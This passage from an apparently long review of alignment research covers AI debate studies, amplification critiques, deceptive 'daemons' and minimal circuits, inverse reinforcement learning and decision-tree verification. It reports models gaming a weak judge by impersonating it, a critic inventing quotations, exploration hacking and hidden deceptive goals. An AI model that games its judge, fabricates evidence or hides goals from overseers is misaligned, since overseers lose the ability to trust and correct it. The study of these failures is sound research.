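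Poor judges may also have contributed to the DeepMind result. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), DeepMind researchers noted that a weak model may be too limited to follow the arguments, which makes its verdicts very noisy. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

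Debate may help human judges even when it does not help weaker AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. The debaters had no hidden text. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs about the general topic.

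| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, while the declines were not. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate can therefore correct some mistaken beliefs, which is evidence against the fear that people will only hear what they want to hear. But a single judge was right 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 90% that Barnes and her team wanted, so one judge is still a poor supervisor.

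Questions with no known answer, like the ambiguous drawing, remain harder to study. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro and colleagues used subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. That gives an advantage to sincere debaters, even when they are wrong.

### Training and the remaining gaps

The 2018 paper proposed debate as a training method, but most of these studies tested it only as a way to help a judge choose an answer. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues worked out what else a developer would have to show in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). The paper, which Irving co-wrote, comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. The developer would have to argue that training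 had made the agent good at debate, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the agent would stay honest in use, and that its occasional errors would not be catastrophic.

The UK AISI team did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind. Prover-estimator debate might deal with obfuscated arguments, but only where the stability condition holds. The argument would also require human judgments to reward correct answers reliably enough. The team knew of no robust way to rule out "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying some successful strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, a debater might always withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it.

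*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what debate training does in practice. Shah, who had welcomed the proposal in 2018, is a co-author. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They compared ordinary training, in which the judge sees only a solution, with debate, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the solution before the judge evaluates it. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

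Under ordinary training, the model learned to fool the judge. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its gains. Peak accuracy with debate was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

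The critic did not become the honest debater of the 2018 proposal, though. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack nearly every solution, because it earned reward only when the judge ruled against the solution. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Worley's doubt about whether judges can reliably punish lying still applies, although the solver's accuracy improved. Letting the solver reply to the criticism made up for much of the judge's weakness.

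Debate also needed strict word limits. Without them, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, and Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce players that fool the judge unless developers restrict them. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning this way, but also kept it from explaining subtle errors, much as Dai had feared in 2018. Mathematics is also a favorable test, since a judge can sometimes work out the answer independently. Nobody knows yet whether the benefits will extend to open-ended research or questions of value, where people have no known answers to check against and most need the help.

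## Amplification, hidden goals and learning from behavior

Amplification, Christiano's earlier answer to the problem that debate addresses, also drew detailed criticism in May 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a long list of objections with Christiano's replies inserted, and Shah made the post a highlight of issue 7. Yudkowsky complained overall that he could not find a version of the plan in which all the parts worked at once. Each answer Christiano gave to one objection seemed to him to make another difficulty worse.

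### Yudkowsky's objections

In amplification, many short-lived helpers each work on a small piece of a problem. Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another, none of them seeing the whole problem. Yudkowsky argued that such a system does not inherit the good intentions of its parts. If moral people operate the parts of a mechanical computer by following rules about which symbol to write next, their morality does not affect the result, because none of them knows what the machine is computing. Christiano replied that he was not relying on good parts to make a good whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimizes for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such optimization, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search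 together, which would leave him with the original problem.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the helpers could achieve much. He imagined agents that know only arithmetic in the morning, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stop. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He suspected that they could do it only by mechanically running a cleverer program that they didn't understand, in which case their good intentions would again be useless. Longer-lived helpers would not solve this, because the AI learns by imitating them and nobody could collect enough examples of people working for a month. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far intellectual work can be split up. He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

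Yudkowsky was most interested in the plan's use of imitation. Suppose developers reward an AI for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can test whether a program solves cubes, but it is much harder to tell whether it also uses the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. A perfect copy of a trustworthy programmer would avoid this problem, since it would have no aims that the programmer lacks. But Yudkowsky thought it was harder to copy a person perfectly than to outperform them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. An AI that could copy a person exactly would probably already be superhuman, and a copy that only passed human inspection could hide anything a human inspector would miss.

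Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He planned to use amplification to produce a smarter overseer, which would examine the copy's internal workings as well as its output. He called this informed oversight and wanted to combine it with techniques for preventing rare but disastrous failures. The copies could then make plenty of mistakes without becoming dangerous. He said he would largely give up hope for the approach if someone convinced him that either part was impossible.

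Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that the networks doing the imitating might themselves be untrustworthy. Christiano had once suggested training a very large number of them, perhaps a million, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and consulting a real person when they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated the cost. Suppose a group of human helpers exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest network could do serious damage by corrupting a billion of them. The network then has to shift only a millionth of its probability away from what the humans would really write. Each comparison with a real person is therefore very weak evidence against it. After $N$ comparisons, its credibility relative to an honest network falls to about

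$$(1 - 10^{-6})^N \approx e^{-N/10^6}$$

A million comparisons, each taking a person a day of thought, would reduce it by less than a factor of three. Yudkowsky estimated that sorting through a million networks would take 14 million comparisons, possibly for every dishonest network. Christiano thought a cleverer method might need only a few comparisons per network, but he had already become pessimistic about large ensembles. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the plan.

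Yudkowsky concluded that the approach could produce a safe, powerful AI only if its builders already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real, but thought that other approaches to alignment would have them too.

Shah worried most about splitting tasks and about imperfect imitation. He had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be split, but was optimistic that experiments would settle the question. He had some hope for informed oversight if researchers developed strong tools for interpreting networks, but much less if it also needed formal verification, which he did not expect to scale that far.

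### Experiments on splitting tasks

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, was already studying how well people can do complex work when each sees only a small part of it. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes two web apps for such experiments. In Mosaic, participants broke questions into smaller ones, while Relay let the researchers see how people divided up work when free to choose their own method. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists an experiment in which people worked together on programming puzzles in the style of Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems for programmers.

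*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment in which participants took ten-minute turns. Some of the work was easy to divide. For one problem about prime numbers, a participant could write a fast test for whether a number is prime without understanding the rest of the problem. But someone first had to see that the group needed such a test.

In 2020, Ought reported a more controlled experiment, which Shah summarized in issue 86 of the Alignment Newsletter. One player made a claim about a movie review, which was true half the time, and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. An opponent chose quotations against it, and a different judge evaluated each step without seeing the review or the other steps. If any judge rejected a step, the whole claim failed. Judges did about as well as chance when the argument was not split up, and reached 65% accuracy with one level of splitting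 and 69% with two. These figures are probably slightly too high because the researchers adjusted some settings after seeing the data.

Some false claims survived because the opponent lacked the space to rebut them, or because a single step was still too complex for the judge. True claims often failed when the evidence was in the tone of a whole paragraph rather than in any single quotation. Because one rejected step defeats a claim, true claims are also more likely to fail as arguments get longer. If judges wrongly rejected 5% of valid steps, a true claim with twenty steps would survive only about 36% of the time. Shah did not draw strong conclusions from the low accuracy, since questions with clearer answers than those about movie reviews might give better results.

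Ought later turned from human participants to language models. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) described a method in which a person inspects the steps a language-model program has taken, finds the one that failed, and improves it, for example by splitting it into smaller steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports that models perform well when they break questions into parts, and that their written reasoning then reflects more accurately why they chose their answers.

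These results show that splitting up a task can help people check an argument and answer some kinds of questions. The experiments did not test Yudkowsky's example, in which a group has to discover an idea that none of its members could understand alone. Shah's hope that experiments would settle the question was too optimistic, at least for experiments on this scale.

### Hidden goals and small circuits

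A good overseer may not be enough if training produces a system that only pretends to share the overseer's goals. In *Open question* (2018), which Shah covered in issue 6, Christiano imagined searching for a program that has made good predictions in the past and then relying on it. The search might find a daemon that has other goals and predicts well only because it has realized that the search rejects bad predictors. When conditions change, it may start giving predictions that serve its own ends.

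Christiano was fairly convinced that this would happen in Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every possible program and favors short ones. A short program can run for a very long time, long enough to scheme. He suspected that selecting for efficiency instead would get rid of daemons, because a daemon has to work out whether predicting well is in its interest. A program that skips this step could predict just as well with less computation, and it could never decide to cheat.

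To make the idea precise, Christiano considered Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute a simple function such as "and", "or" or "not". The number of gates measures the total work. He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting his own behavior to a certain accuracy, could ever be a daemon.

The natural way to prove that the smallest circuit can't be a daemon is to give a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit. Cryptography is an obstacle, because a daemon's circuit could be so scrambled that no efficient procedure can separate its scheming from its useful work, even if a smaller circuit exists. Christiano also lacked a clear definition of a daemon. He didn't think the question mattered much in itself, since realistic training methods strongly favor simplicity, but he hoped that looking for an answer would produce better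 concepts.

Evan Hubinger, who did his research at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, gave an answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He considered a large collection of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data." A circuit could store the solutions, but it would need more gates for every added task. Eventually it should take fewer gates to include a learning algorithm that finds a model for each task and then runs it. The models it finds don't have to be as small as possible, even though the whole circuit is. The fastest way of searching for a model may turn up one that is simple, slow and deceptive. If that happens on even one task, the smallest circuit for the whole collection will sometimes behave deceptively.

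The argument assumes that the fastest solution involves learning and that learning sometimes produces a deceptive model. One commenter pointed out that the formal proof would work equally well with any other property in place of deception. Another comment, which appears to be Shah's draft for the newsletter, called the hypothesis intriguing but not yet convincing. This commenter reasoned that people use machine learning because they can't write down a direct solution, but the fastest program might contain one. Hubinger replied that it is hard to see what would beat a step-by-step search for a task like finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter still expected good built-in shortcuts to be faster than learning.

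By then, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The term refers to cases in which a trained model is itself an optimizer. They thanked Shah, among others, for comments.

In issue 6, Shah wrote that he still did not know what to think about daemons. He thought they seemed unlikely to arise in the neural networks of 2018 but could arise in larger ones. He wanted more clarity because most alignment research at the time aimed to give systems the right training signal. That would not have helped with daemons, which can appear even when the signal is right.

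Much larger networks now exist. According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is some evidence that models don't generally tend to develop hidden goals, but it cannot rule out the daemon Christiano described, which would predict well as long as doing so served its own ends.

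### When people misunderstand the world

Inverse reinforcement learning has a different weakness, since it can learn the wrong goal from someone who is trying to show the right one. Suppose a woman steering a robot presses a button that she thinks will move it left, but the robot moves down instead. Software that assumes she understands the controls will conclude that she wanted the robot to go down.

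Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to learn what people believe about the world before inferring what they want. Their model of a person choosing action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The person is more likely to choose actions with a higher expected value $Q$. This value depends on the reward $R$, the value $V$ of the next situation $s'$ (discounted by $\gamma$), and the person's beliefs $T$ about which situation will follow. Reddy and colleagues let $T$ differ from reality, whereas earlier methods assumed that the two matched.

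$R$ and $T$ both affect $Q$, but an observer sees only the actions. Someone who keeps overshooting a target may enjoy overshooting, or may want to stop there but misjudge momentum. Even knowing the goal doesn't help if the observer watches only one task, because any behavior is then consistent with a belief that every button leads straight to the target.

Reddy and colleagues therefore watched the same person do several tasks with different, known rewards. The person's beliefs stayed the same across tasks, so a single $T$ had to explain all the behavior. They could then use that $T$ to infer the reward in a new task. In a simulated grid with scrambled controls, their method recovered the right rewards, which standard inverse reinforcement learning could not do. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

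They also tested the learned beliefs on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine landing sites served as the nine tasks. Players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and their actions made more sense if they thought the game was slower than it was. The researchers used this inferred belief to help players land. Each time a player acted, the software predicted where the player expected the craft to go next and replaced the action with one that would take it there.

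Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. They succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with assistance ($p < 0.0001$ for both). The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and players could switch between thrusters quickly enough to steady it.

| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
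| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The last three rows give players' average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. Players reported that they still crashed fairly often.

The experiment does not prove that the players had false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that people might know how something moves but be unable to plan with that knowledge, and so fall back on a simpler model, though the assistance works in either case. The human study also inferred only where players wanted to go next, and the researchers tested the inference of whole reward functions only on simulated people.

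Shah liked that the paper had experiments with real humans. He wrote that if a system assumes the person it learns from is nearly optimal, it can't learn where that person is likely to be wrong and will struggle to do better than that person. His summary was too generous in saying that the model of a person's beliefs could be an arbitrary neural network. The paper's models for continuous tasks had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues thought that larger ones would need better ways of excluding false explanations.

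Another way to avoid the problem is to ask people to rank attempts at a task instead of demonstrating it well. Issue 86 of the Alignment Newsletter covered such a method by Daniel Brown and colleagues, which tests a candidate reward function by checking whether it reproduces the ranking. This takes much less computation than training a new agent for each candidate. A player who can't land a spacecraft can usually tell which of two landings went better, though mistaken beliefs can still affect the rankings.

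*A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) presents a method for updating inferred rewards as new observations arrive. Its example is a robot that has to slip past patrolling guards it can see only some of the time. Shah welcomed the attempt to reduce computation, but he thought that inferring others' goals in order to plan around them was not very important for alignment. He was also confused by a graph in which starting again from random weights seemed to work better than building on the previous estimate.

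### Proofs about a copy of the network

A system trained toward the right goal can still fail in a situation that nobody tested. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) wanted to rule out some of these failures by mathematical proof. Such proofs are often impractical for neural networks, so they trained a decision tree to copy the network and proved properties of the tree instead. A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ball is to the left of a certain point.

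Their method, VIPER, first records what the network does in many games and trains a tree to make the same choices. The tree then plays. Its mistakes take it into situations that the network would rarely reach, so VIPER records what the network would do there, adds this to the data and trains another tree. After many rounds it keeps the best one. It also concentrates on situations where a mistake would be expensive, giving each situation $s$ the weight

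$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This is the difference between the value of continuing as the network would and the value of making the worst available move. The weighting made the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes to get a perfect score in Atari Pong, compared with 7,967 for a similar method without the weighting. Both trees took a few numbers as input, such as the position and velocity of the ball, instead of the image on the screen.

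The most complete proof was for a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes had played perfectly in tests, but the verification software found a case where it could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding a rule to the tree, and found that a slightly longer paddle would also fix it. They then proved that the repaired tree never loses. They only had to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps, since the same argument can then be repeated. The original network did not fail in the case the software had found, but nobody could say whether it failed in others.

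For Atari Pong, they had no exact model of how the game works, so they couldn't prove that the tree would win. Instead, they measured its robustness, meaning how far the input numbers can change before the tree chooses a different action. This took just under three seconds for each of five random situations. A leading tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five and had not finished the other after an hour.

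The remaining proofs were about cartpole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree with only three nodes would never let the pole fall too far, but only for ten time steps and with simplified physics. They also wanted to prove that the pole would settle back upright. Neither the network nor its tree did this, despite perfect scores, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers had to make a new tree that copied a different controller, and they proved that it would bring the pole back from a small range of starting positions, again using approximate physics.

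Shah noted that many people expected to need proofs that AI systems are safe. He did not yet understand what kind of theorems they had in mind, so he declined to speculate about how this paper related to them. He thought the robustness result was the most relevant, since developers won't generally have a perfect model of the world. Robustness is a much weaker guarantee than never losing, because a controller that did the same harmful thing in every situation would be perfectly robust.

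Larger tasks also need larger trees. Bastani and colleagues used a tree with 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot, and it still scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 points against 4,189). *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can look up the rules behind a particular decision in a VIPER tree, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. A computer may still be able to verify a deep tree, but someone has to decide which properties to verify, and a tree they can't follow gives them little help with that.
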